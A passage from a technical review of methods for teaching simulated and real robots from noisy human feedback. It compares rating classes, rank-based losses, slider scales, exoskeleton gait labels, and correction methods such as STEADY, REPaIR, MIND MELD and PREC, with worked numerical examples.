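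### Half an hour of ratings, half an hour of choices

White and colleagues asked 20 people who had no experience with the tasks to train simulated robots. Seven taught a two-legged robot called Cheetah to run, seven taught a robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order.

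In the questionnaires, people found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, and felt they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two methods equally. In the cup-and-ball experiment, by contrast, the two groups reported similar workloads, and in the translation study, people found comparing slightly easier.

Participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so they judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. Comparing took longest for the running robot, where the two clips often looked very similar.

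The robots trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better. One person's ratings produced a runner that failed badly. White and colleagues also report results for only the three most successful of the seven participants, and in those results ratings consistently did better than comparisons. That selection leaves out the unreliable teachers, who matter most for judging how well a method copes with noise. The study also used only two classes, so it tested binary feedback rather than the finer ratings the method was designed for.

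### How many classes?

To test finer ratings, one of the researchers rated the runner's movements using two to eight classes, training three robots for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, a walking robot learned better with more classes, but a four-legged robot learned best with two or three. White and colleagues suspect that the four-legged robot did worse with more classes because their simulated rater used evenly spaced boundaries.

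To calculate what people lose by using fewer classes, suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the person's judgement has a random error of 1.25 points, and the software sorts the judged scores into classes of equal width.

| Number of classes | Movements in the wrong class | Correlation of class with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.91 |
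| 8 | 55% | 0.92 |
| Exact score | – | 0.92 |

Two classes discard a lot of information, but five keep nearly all of it because the distinctions they lose are mostly noise. The share of wrong labels rises quickly with the number of classes, but this does little harm here because most wrong labels are only one class off. The calculation assumes that people judge equally well however many classes there are. White and colleagues argue that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are many, which would make eight classes worse than the table suggests.

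### Changes proposed in 2025

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a new formula for the class probabilities. It replaces the product in the exponent with the squared distance from the centre of the class:

$$Q_i \propto e^{-k\left(\tilde R - \frac{B_i+B_{i+1}}{2}\right)^2}$$

If all classes are equally wide, this gives the same probabilities as the old formula. Otherwise, the point where one class becomes more likely than the next moves from the boundary between them to halfway between their centres. Suppose a person calls most movements good, so that the boundary between "bad" and "good" lies at 0.2. The centres are 0.1 and 0.6, so the switch happens at 0.35. A movement at 0.3 is on the good side of the boundary, but the new formula makes "bad" more likely.

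Rose and colleagues tested both formulas with five values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10. They recommend a value near 1, saying it worked best in most cases, although $k = 1$ had the highest average in only six of the twelve cases in their results. Their simulated ratings contained no mistakes, so the highest values should have done best if $k$ only measured trust in the labels. Evidently $k$ also affects how smoothly the network learns. Ordinary network settings mattered too. With two classes, changing the activation function, the curve applied inside the network's units, raised the runner's reward from 130 to almost 300. The researchers describe the paper as work in progress.

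*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses the classes to train the policy directly. The method summarises the movements in every class except the best by their average and spread, then pushes the robot's behaviour away from each summary, most strongly for the worst class. The printed formula has the wrong sign. It subtracts a measure of difference from a quantity that the algorithm maximises, which would pull the robot towards the bad movements. Wu and colleagues report better performance than with the original method in simulated tasks. With human teachers, however, a good movement mistakenly rated "very bad" would mislead the robot through both the reward model and the push.

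### Ranking one movement from each class

The 2026 paper *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* does without boundaries. Its method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), draws one movement at random from each class and ranks the drawn movements by predicted return. The lowest gets rank 0 and the highest $n-1$, matching the numbers of the classes. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted rank $\hat R_i$ and the person's class $c_i$:

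$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R_i - c_i\big)^2$$

Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they can't be used to calculate which small adjustments to a neural network would help. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as two predictions approach and pass each other.

In the laptop example with 2 instead of 7, the bad class contains the movements at 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. Each of the three possible draws combines one of these with the only neutral movement and the only good one. A model that ranks all five movements correctly has no loss on two of the draws. On the third, it ranks the movement at 20 centimetres above the one at 15, contrary to the labels, and has a loss of 2/3. Its average loss is 0.22, compared with 2.4 for a model that prefers to pass as close as possible to the laptop.

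R4's developers argue that the older loss pulls all movements in a class towards the same predicted return, even though they may differ in quality. This applies to the middle classes, but in the best and worst classes the older loss keeps favouring more extreme predictions. R4 has no such pull in any class, because its loss is the same for any order within a class.

When classes differ in size, the drawing procedure gives a misplaced label the most influence in the smallest class. If a class contains only one movement, that movement appears in every draw, while each movement in a class of 40 appears in one draw in 40. Some participants in the study with human ratings put only one movement in a class.

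### What the guarantee covers

The developers prove that a reward model minimizes R4's loss if and only if it ranks every movement in a higher class above every movement in a lower one. The proof assumes that the person has a fixed reward function and sorts the movements into classes without error, that the reward model can represent this function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. A second proof allows each soft rank to be off by up to 0.41 with four classes and up to 0.31 with ten.

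The guarantee covers only the rated movements and the order of their classes. A reward model can satisfy it and still rank two "good" movements in the wrong order, or greatly overestimate the reward of a path that nobody has rated.

The developers' argument about noisy labels is less complete. The squared loss for a movement is smallest when its predicted rank equals its average label. If a truly better movement also gets the higher label on average, the predicted order should still be correct, even when many individual labels are wrong. The argument doesn't cover how mistakes affect which movements the software draws together. It also doesn't hold for a person who consistently marks down good paths on the far side of the desk.

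In a simulated balancing task, the developers moved some of the labels up or down by one class, with equal probability. R4 performed about as well with 80 per cent of the labels moved as rating-based reinforcement learning did with 10 per cent. However, equal shifts up and down largely preserve the average label, so the test used the kind of noise that suits R4 best.

### R4 with simulated and human ratings

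The developers then compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons between two movements, using six simulated tasks. Every method got the same number of answers, so the teacher had to watch twice as many movements for the comparison methods. According to the paper's text, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three tasks. At the paper's own significance threshold of 0.0125, its tables support this for only one task, in which a humanoid learns to stand.

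The simulated teacher also rated movements more accurately than a human would. In one walking task, it sorted the first 40 movements into 16 classes without a mistake. A label with 16 classes can carry up to 4 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most 1. If Miller's limit of about 2.5 bits for human judgments also holds for robot movements, human ratings would have had a smaller advantage over comparisons.

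The eight people in the human study rated the movements of a hopping robot, a simulated arm that had to reach a target, or both. Each person chose to use between 4 and 12 classes and could extend the scale if they saw something worse than their lowest class. They could also skip clips they were unsure about. The developers trained robots with both rating methods, using 100 ratings per person and task.

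| Task | Final reward, R4 | Final reward, older rating method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping robot | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

This is better evidence than the simulations, because the labels came from people and both methods learned from the same labels. But the instructions ranked typical behaviours from worst to best, for example placing several hops above a single hop, so participants had less freedom to develop different feedback strategies than people who teach a robot at home. Those who filled in a workload survey rated their workload at 2.05 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether choosing between clips would have been easier.

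### A slider between two movements

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, ask how much better one movement is than another. The person sees two paths, $P$ and $Q$, and moves a slider between −1 (strongly prefer $Q$) and 1 (strongly prefer $P$). Without error, the position would be

$$\psi = \frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $r$ is the person's reward, $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two available paths, and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that says how soon the person pushes the slider to the end. The software learns $\alpha$ together with the weights of the features, so two people can have the same preferences although one uses the ends freely and the other stays near the middle. It assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same throughout the session.

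Wilde and colleagues ask people to compare two movements. In reward sketching, an earlier method, people instead score individual parts of a single movement, using a slider to mark the robot's progress towards its goal as they watch.

The researchers model mistakes by adding a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $\psi$ and rounding the result to the nearest slider step. Suppose path $P$ is better than $Q$ by 0.4 points and a strong preference starts at 2 points, so the slider should be at 0.2. If $\sigma$ is 0.35, the slider lands on the wrong side of the middle about 28 per cent of the time. A simple choice between the two paths with the same error would be wrong equally often, but the slider will usually still be near the middle, so the software can treat the difference as small.

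The researchers prove that, without noise, the worst reward model compatible with the slider answers is never worse than the worst one compatible with choices about the same pairs. A choice rules out all weights on one side of a plane, while a slider answer anywhere but the ends leaves only the weights that predict that exact position. With noise, this restriction would often exclude the true weights, so the software also treats weights that predict nearby positions as plausible.

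### Which pairs should the robot show?

The software can choose pairs by information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the weights $w$ and $\alpha$:

$$H(w,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[H(w,\alpha \mid \mu)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mu$ is the slider position the person will enter. A pair scores highly if plausible reward models predict different answers, each with fairly low uncertainty. The alternative, maximum regret, takes the best path under each of two plausible sets of weights. It shows the pair for which the robot would lose the most by learning one set when the other was right.

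Wilde and colleagues tested both rules in a driving simulation with ten features, such as speed and distance from another car. They combined 71 sets of preferences with four values of $\alpha$ and set the slider error to 0.1. For comparison, they simulated people who could answer only "first", "second" or "about equal". The table shows the results after 20 questions. Alignment is 1 when the learned weights have exactly the right proportions.

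| How the software chose pairs | Alignment, choices | Alignment, slider | Share of best reward, choices | Share of best reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.90 | 98% | 100% |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.75 | 96% | 100% |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.77 | 93% | 99% |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower alignments for information gain, 0.77 and 0.86. With either set of figures, the slider improved the learned weights noticeably but the car's driving only slightly, because choices already led to nearly the best path. Choices were also at a disadvantage because simulated people answered "about equal" whenever the slider would have been less than halfway to either end, while real people may save that answer for closer cases. The researchers report that choices without this option did slightly worse still. With a slider error of 0.3, sliders still did better on both measures.

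### Serving drinks with a robot arm

The researchers next showed people videos of a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm, bringing a drink to a customer. The paths differed in the drink, speed, height and how the arm dealt with a pan in its way. Eighteen people took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second, and each answered ten questions for each method. In a pilot with three people, the researchers had estimated a slider error of 0.35, more than three times the value in the main simulation. The slider moved in steps of 0.1, much smaller than this error.

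Reward models trained with the slider predicted answers to new slider questions significantly better than models trained with choices (p < 0.001 in both experiments). Predictions were scored by log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the actual answers. In the second experiment, the score was −28.8 for the slider and −46.0 for choices. If these are natural logarithms, treating all 21 slider positions as equally likely for each of the ten questions would score −30.4. The models trained with choices scored much lower than that, so they must have given too much probability to wrong answers. The models trained with the slider scored only slightly higher. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the high estimate of $\sigma$ suggests their model of slider error may be inaccurate.

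Participants didn't notice a clear benefit from the slider. When the software chose pairs by information gain, they rated the path learned with the slider 4.5 out of 5 and the path learned with choices 4.2. With random pairs, the ratings were 3.6 for the slider and 3.9 for choices. Neither difference was significant. Participants found choices easier, rating them 4.5 and 4.6 for ease in the two experiments, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider (p < 0.01). They also rated the slider no more expressive than choices. Ten questions may have been enough to find a good path with either method, in which case a more accurate reward would help only in a harder task.

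### Classes and comparisons in an exoskeleton

A person can also assign each movement to a class and compare it with the previous movement. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) used this combination in *ROIAL* (Region of Interest Active Learning) for a powered exoskeleton, a robot worn on the legs that walks for its user. The method is designed to learn how much the user likes every available gait while mostly avoiding gaits that feel unsafe.

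Each gait has a hidden utility $f$, and thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < b_3$ divide the utilities into four classes. The probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid f) = g\!\left(\frac{b_y - f}{c}\right) - g\!\left(\frac{b_{y-1} - f}{c}\right)$$

where $g$ is the logistic curve, $c$ sets the amount of noise, and the outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity. For example, take thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, noise of 0.3 and a gait with a utility of 1.1, just inside "neutral". The model expects the label "neutral" 54 per cent of the time, "bad" 39 per cent, "good" 5 per cent and "very bad" 2 per cent. A label from a neighbouring class is therefore only weak evidence against the estimated utility, while a label two classes away is strong evidence.

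A label with four classes can carry up to 2 bits of information, and comparisons help to order gaits within a class. Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because labeling consistently requires the user to remember all earlier gaits, while comparing requires remembering only the last one. Their simulations used more noise for labels than for comparisons, but this difference was assumed, not measured.

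Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of the 1,750 gaits, which differed in step length, step duration and two movements of the pelvis. They labelled every gait and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant the user never wanted to repeat the gait, and "good" meant they would walk with it for a long time. Practical definitions like these give people the same reference points, which a number from 0 to 10 does not.

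After 30 gaits, the model predicted the labels of the last ten, and most predictions were within one class of the user's answer. This is a weak test because the researchers left out gaits they expected to be very bad, and a program that always answered "neutral" would be within one class of "bad", "neutral" and "good". Li and colleagues list the high noise in users' labels as a limitation and suspect that experience and the order of the gaits contribute to it.

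The algorithm stops offering a gait when even an optimistic estimate of its utility falls below the lowest threshold. This protects the user from discomfort, but a single mistaken "very bad" rating can permanently rule out similar gaits.

### When the boundaries move

Sorting ratings into classes removes their exact values, but the software still needs a boundary between one class and the next. Suppose two people rank the same 20 movements identically, but the generous one calls the best 15 good and the strict one only the best five. If the software pools their 40 labels, half of them are "good", so it treats the best ten movements as good. Ten labels then look like mistakes, five from each person. If the software sets a separate boundary for each person, all 40 labels fit.

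R4 would have the same trouble with pooled labels. It could sample the strict person's sixth-best movement, labeled "bad", and the generous person's fifteenth-best, labeled "good", and would then learn from a pair in the wrong order. The R4 paper reports participants' ratings on each person's own scale, and cautions that comparing raw ratings across people may be inappropriate without a model of how the scales differ.

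Rose and colleagues tested four simulated raters, each with a different level of strictness, on the running robot. With the original formula, the level of strictness that worked best depended on whether there were two classes or six. With the new formula, the most lenient rater gave the best results in both cases, and performance varied less overall. Each rater kept to one standard, so the test covers differences between people but not changes in one person's standard over time.

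A person who becomes stricter during a session is harder to handle than two people with different standards, because the time of the change is unknown. ROIAL fixed its thresholds before the first step, and rating-based reinforcement learning uses one set of boundaries for all ratings at a time. If someone rates a path "good" and rates the same path "neutral" an hour later, both methods treat the difference as noise. R4 lets people add classes as the robot improves, which makes room for better movements at the top of the scale but doesn't change the labels of earlier ones.

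## Can noisy ratings be corrected after they are given?

STEADY, the filter that Yu and colleagues built for scores from 0 to 10, recalculates the boundary between good and bad scores after every score, using only the numbers the person has entered. Other correction methods also use outside information, such as the task's own reward or other people's answers, so they can repair some errors that STEADY can't detect.

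### How STEADY sorts scores

STEADY splits the person's first 20 scores at their average. Scores above the average form a positive group and the rest form a negative one. STEADY then adds each later score to whichever group makes the distance between the two groups larger. Yu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. As long as the groups don't overlap, it equals the difference between their averages.

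Suppose the positive group has ten scores averaging 7, the negative group has ten averaging 3, and the person enters a 6. Adding the 6 to the positive group would lower its average to 6.91 and leave the two averages 3.91 apart. Adding it to the negative group would raise that group's average to 3.27 and leave them 3.73 apart. The 6 counts as positive because that leaves the larger gap, and by the same calculation a 4 counts as negative. For a generous person whose groups average 9 and 6, the boundary would be 7.5, so even a 7 would count as negative.

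The boundary also depends on the size of the groups. If they contain $n_+$ and $n_-$ scores with averages $m_+$ and $m_-$ and don't overlap, it lies at

$$\frac{(n_-+1)\,m_+ + (n_++1)\,m_-}{n_++n_-+2}$$

With 60 positive and 20 negative scores, the boundary in the first example drops from 5 to about 4. The lower boundary helps when a person becomes stricter as the robot improves, because a movement that used to get a 7 can now get a 5 and still count as positive.

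If a new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups, STEADY also swaps their outliers, moving the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive one.

Finally, STEADY gives each score a weight. If a score is further from the other group than its own group's average is, its weight is 1 plus the share of its group that lies between the other group's average and the score. For example, if the positive scores form a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, about 50% of them lie between the other group's average and 7, and about 34% lie between 7 and 8. An 8 therefore gets a weight of 1 + 0.50 + 0.34 = 1.84, and the learning algorithm receives +1.84 in place of the 8.

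A score on the side of its group that faces the other group should count for less. The printed formula subtracts the first share but adds the second, so a 5, the more doubtful score, gets a weight of 0.98, while a 6 gets 0.84. Subtracting both shares would give the 5 a weight of 0.02 and the 6 a weight of 0.16, so the plus sign may be a misprint.

### The test on the robot

Yu and colleagues used the feedback from their button-pressing study to train 225 TAMER models, 45 for each way of handling feedback. Each model learned from one person's feedback. They then ran every model ten times on the real robot and added up the programmed rewards in each run, which could total between −50 and 14.

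| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" from the other 45 people | 4.22 |
| Scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Scores split at the average of the latest 20 | 6.07 |

All four differences were significant (p < 0.0003 for binary feedback and p < 0.0001 for the others). Pressing the button earned 10 points, so a lead of 4.22 points equals about four more successes in ten runs if nothing else changes.

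The last three rows are the clearest evidence for STEADY because both sides of each comparison used the same people's scores. The figures also imply that uncorrected scores did 0.9 points worse than binary feedback, so in this test the advantage of scores depended on the filter. STEADY changes both the labels and their weights, but the researchers did not test its labels without the weights, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

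Subtracting 5 from every score makes some scores negative, and Yu and colleagues say TAMER performs poorly without negative scores. A constant offset doesn't affect comparisons between actions that the person has scored, but the robot had 3,500 combinations of state and action, and the film showed only 100 actions. If the predictions for unscored actions start near zero, a generous person's 6 for a bad action becomes +1, which makes that action look better than every unscored one.

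The sliding window adapts fastest to a change in the person's standards, but it did worst, even though the researchers chose its length after trying windows of 1 to 200 scores. A likely reason is that the window's average also changes with the robot's performance. After a run of good movements, the average is high, so a good movement that scores slightly below it counts as bad.

STEADY can make a similar mistake at the start. If an arm carrying coffee keeps well clear of the laptop in its first 20 movements and gets only 7s, 8s and 9s, STEADY still puts some of them in the negative group. It also gives large slips more weight, because it weights a score by how extreme it is, regardless of how reliable it is. If the negative group is centred on 3, someone who enters a 2 instead of an 8 turns a positive label into a strongly negative one.

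STEADY can't correct a person's feedback strategy either, because it never uses the robot's movement. If a person gives high scores to fast movements that spill coffee, STEADY turns those scores into confident positive labels. The test also covered only one simple task, and the models learned from recorded feedback, so teachers couldn't respond to what the robot had learned.

### Rescaling and repeated questions

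A simpler correction is to subtract each person's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness and in how widely people spread their scores, if everyone rates equally good movements. Suppose one person sees only wide detours around a laptop and gives them an average of 8, while another sees only close passes and gives them an average of 4. After rescaling, both averages are 0, so the scores no longer reflect the real difference between the routes.

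Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If someone finds all the movements equally good and wavers between 7 and 8, rescaling makes that wavering look as important as another person's difference between 3 and 9. Rescaling also doesn't correct for unequal steps between the numbers on a person's scale, or for people using different rating strategies. In the study of translation ratings, rescaling raised agreement between people only slightly, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

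Averaging several ratings of the same movement reduces only random error. The same is true of the label counts that Griffith and colleagues use for binary feedback. If a person is correct 86 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is correct 95 per cent of the time and the majority of five 98 per cent.

Having people rate the same movements repeatedly is an inefficient way to train a reward model. In the linear model, 25 movements rated four times each determine the weights no better than 100 different movements rated once, and they cover fewer situations. Repeated ratings are more useful for measuring a person's random error. At the pace of the button-pressing study, rating 20 clips a second time takes three minutes. The differences between the two sets of scores, after subtracting any overall shift, estimate the error to within about 16 per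 cent.

The timing of repeated ratings also matters. If a person becomes one point more generous halfway through a session, a movement rated once in each half averages half a point higher than an equally good one rated only in the first half. A designer who repeats only some movements should therefore remove this shift from the ratings before averaging them.

### Trusting large gaps more than small ones

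Rather than change the scores, software can adjust how much it trusts the difference between them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, convert scores for whole movements into comparisons. Because the software can compare every movement with every other, 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs. For each pair, the reward model has to match a target probability that the movement with the higher score is better:

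$$\tilde\mu = 1-\frac{1}{2\,(|s_i-s_j|+2)^2}$$

With a target of 1, training would keep widening the gap between the two predicted returns. For scores that differ by 1 point, the target is 0.94, and training on that pair stops widening the gap once it reaches 2.8. This reduces the damage when two similar scores are in the wrong order.

The table compares these targets with the probability that the higher-scored movement really is better. The probabilities are based on a random error of 1.25 points per score, roughly the minimum for the button-pressing clips, and on treating all true differences as equally likely before seeing the scores.

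| Difference between scores | Target probability | Probability that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues say the target approaches 0.5 when scores are similar, but with their formula and settings it stays above 0.87 for any two different scores. The method therefore treats small differences as too reliable if people are as noisy as the button-pressing scorers. For large differences, a target slightly below 1 is sensible because people sometimes enter the wrong number.

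The researchers tested the method with a simulated teacher and added noise with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8 to the scores, giving typical errors of 0.63 or 0.89 points. At the lower noise level, adaptive targets worked better than fixed ones for both a running robot and an arm that had to press a button. At the higher level, they still helped the arm but gave the runner no advantage over targets of 0 and 1. Both levels are below the minimum estimated for human scorers, and each condition had only three runs.

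Liu and colleagues also report that their method matched or beat one that learns from comparisons and received more than three times as many answers. But in most of the tasks, each score covered 300 steps of movement and each comparison covered two 50-step pieces, so the teacher would have had to watch about as much for either method.

In a small test with people, the screen showed four movements the person had already scored to help them score a new one. Two had predicted returns close to the new movement's, and two followed similar paths. People could revise the old scores or skip a movement that was hard to judge. Showing the scored movements is a promising defence against drift, because people see their earlier standard while choosing a new score. The paper reports that about 300 scores were enough to train a good button-pressing policy, but it gives the number of people first as two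 and later as four. It also includes no test without the reference movements.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports successful learning from feedback with up to 40 per cent noise in three domains. If the noise is random, most of the feedback is still correct. But a robot needs other information to find a mistake that a person repeats every time.

### Checking feedback against the task's reward

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) takes this information from a programmed reward for the task. The reward can be as simple as 100 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for every other step. The robot would eventually learn from this reward alone, but a person's feedback on each action can speed up learning.

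Their method, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), records the highest total reward of any attempt in which the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ and received a given judgement. It then calculates how much to trust a "good":

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a)-\min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max}-\min R_{\max}}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over all recorded actions. The trust in a "bad" rating is $1-t$. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

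Suppose the best totals for a coffee-carrying arm's actions range from −20 to 80, and the best total for one turn around the laptop is 75. A "good" for this turn has a trust of 0.95, and a "bad" has a trust of 0.05. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, which the researchers used for one of their algorithms, REPaIR keeps the "good" and changes the "bad" to "good". If the turn's best total were 30, either judgement would have a trust of 0.5, and REPaIR would ignore it.

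The researchers simulated a robot that had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. Their simulated teacher was always right in some states and always wrong in the others, so asking it again would not have removed the errors. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two combinations of TAMER with a task reward. Each of these algorithms has a setting for how much to trust the teacher, which the researchers fixed at 0.8 with REPaIR and set to ten different values without REPaIR.

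REPaIR helped most when feedback was correct in 40 per cent of states. At that level, it did significantly better than all ten settings of two algorithms and eight settings of the third. With perfect feedback, it did worse than five settings of one TAMER version and six of the other. A designer who knows how reliable the teacher is can therefore sometimes do better without REPaIR.

Part of the loss with perfect feedback may come from how REPaIR handles small mistakes. In the simulation, adding an unnecessary object and removing it again lowers the total by only 2 points, while the best totals span more than 100. If the robot still succeeds, a correct rating of "bad" for adding the object gets a trust value of about 0.02, and the thresholds for two of the three algorithms would turn it into praise.

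An object detector, instead of a person, gave feedback to a real robot learning to grasp a cup. The robot's gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. REPaIR had the highest average reward, but with only five runs per method, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

REPaIR also requires the programmed reward to include everything that matters. If the reward covers only delivery speed, the direct path over the laptop earns the highest total. When the person marks this path "bad", REPaIR gives the rating a trust of 0 and changes it to a positive one. The designers could add a penalty for passing over the laptop, but then the robot wouldn't need the person to teach it that preference.

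*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) presents a method that does not require a correct reward. It combines an imperfect reward with a person's suggestions of better actions, which may also be imperfect. The experiments used Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with both simulated and real human teachers. However, a suggested action includes information that a low rating lacks, namely what the robot should do instead.

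### Calibrating the teacher

Researchers can also find a person's systematic errors by asking questions with known answers. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) did this in a driving simulator. People watched a car drive and turned a steering wheel to show how it should have steered. For a set of prepared drives, a planning program calculated the best steering angle at every moment, so the researchers could see whether a person turned too far, not far enough, too early or too late.

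They trained a neural network on the answers of 76 people. The network takes a person's steering shortly before and after a given moment, and a few numbers that describe their personal style, and predicts how far their steering angle is from the best one. For a new person, the software fits only the style numbers. It then adds the predicted difference to each angle the person gives.

Another 42 people completed the calibration and then taught the car a new route by three methods. The correction brought their steering on the calibration drives 37.6 per cent closer to the best angles, but this somewhat overstates the improvement because the software had fitted their style on those same drives. On the new route, which is a better test, the car reached its goal 2.1 times as often with the correction as with DAgger, a standard method that learns from the same kind of steering without correcting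 it (p < 0.001). The advantage tended to be larger for people who steered later (r = 0.36).

The method assumes that a person makes the same kind of error in every task and throughout the session. Schrum and colleagues expect that people's styles may change over longer periods. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), which describes an earlier version, adds that the calibration assumes a single best solution, although some tasks have several.

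This makes calibration more suitable for labels than for ratings of quality. A robot can measure how far its hand is from a laptop and compare the distance with the person's label. If each label has a random error of 1.25 points, the robot can estimate a constant bias to within about 0.36 points from 12 positions. No instrument can measure how much a person should like a movement, so a designer who asked everyone to give a certain path a 7 would be imposing a preference rather than correcting an error.

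Teachers can also learn to make fewer errors. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), a robot gave people feedback on their driving demonstrations. Their demonstrations improved in two respects (p < 0.001), and the robot learned new tasks better (p = 0.045).

### Noise or a different opinion?

When many people teach similar robots, designers can combine the answers of people who seem to want the same thing. The 2026 paper *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* proposes a method called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). PREC first trains a network to represent movements without human labels, so label noise can't affect this step. It then trains a small number of reward models and assigns each person to the model that best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels. Next, it retrains each model on everyone's labels, but gives the labels of people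 assigned to other models only 5 per cent as much weight. It repeats the assignment and retraining eight times.

Noise makes it harder to assign a person to the right group, but combining several labels can compensate for it. Suppose two groups disagree about one movement in five. If a person labels 50 movements, about ten of the labels help to identify their group. With 16 per cent of labels flipped at random, those ten point to the wrong group less than 1 per cent of the time. With 28 per cent flipped, they do so about 8 per cent of the time.

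The researchers tested PREC on 30 simulated users, each of whom gave different weights to three qualities, such as a steady posture and low energy use. They added noise that changed 16 or 28 per cent of the users' labels. With 50 or 100 labels per user, robots trained with PREC generally satisfied the users better than robots trained on everyone's labels together or on each user's labels alone. This largely held at both noise levels.

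The best approach depended on how many labels each user gave. In tests with a hopping robot, PREC did much better than the other two approaches when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels each, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. At the pace of the button-pressing study, 50 labels take about seven and a half minutes and 500 take 75 minutes, so grouping is most useful when people have little time to teach.

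All the simulated users called a movement "good" when their own weighted score for it passed 0.5. Real people also differ in strictness, so PREC might put two people who rank all movements identically into different groups because one says "good" more often. The researchers have not yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots.

Repeated questions can help to separate noise from disagreement. If two people hold the same opinions and each gives the wrong label 14 per cent of the time, they should agree on about 76 per cent of movements. If they agree on only 60 per cent, the difference suggests that they truly disagree about

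$$\frac{0.76-0.60}{0.76-0.24} \approx 31\%$$

of them. Without repeats, a designer can't tell whether people disagree because they are careless or because they want different things. Removing the labels that most people contradict would make the data look cleaner in either case, but could also remove a minority's wishes.

The designer can't tell a consistent mistake from a consistent preference by collecting repeat labels. One person may mark down paths on the far side of the desk because those paths are hard to see, and another because they keep their papers there. Both give the same labels every time, and PREC could put them in the same group. The designer can find out which it is by asking each person why, or by showing them the paths again from another angle.

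### What each correction needs

| Correction | What it needs | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| STEADY | Good and bad movements among the first 20 | Differences in scale, some drift |
| Rescaling | Movements of similar quality for each person | Differences in strictness and spread |
| Repeated questions | Extra ratings of the same movements | Random error |
| Adaptive targets (Liu and colleagues) | Scores given on one steady scale | Damage from small scoring errors |
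| REPaIR | A correct reward for the task | Errors that recur in particular states |
| MIND MELD | Calibration tasks with known answers, and earlier participants | A steady personal bias |
| PREC | Many users, some with similar preferences | Random error when each user gives few labels |

A household robot with one teacher can use STEADY, adaptive targets and a few repeated questions from the first day. Calibration and grouping require data from many people, which a manufacturer would have to collect before selling the robot. When designers combine corrections, the order matters. For example, a manufacturer that rescales people's scores before grouping them is less likely to mistake strict scoring for a different preference.
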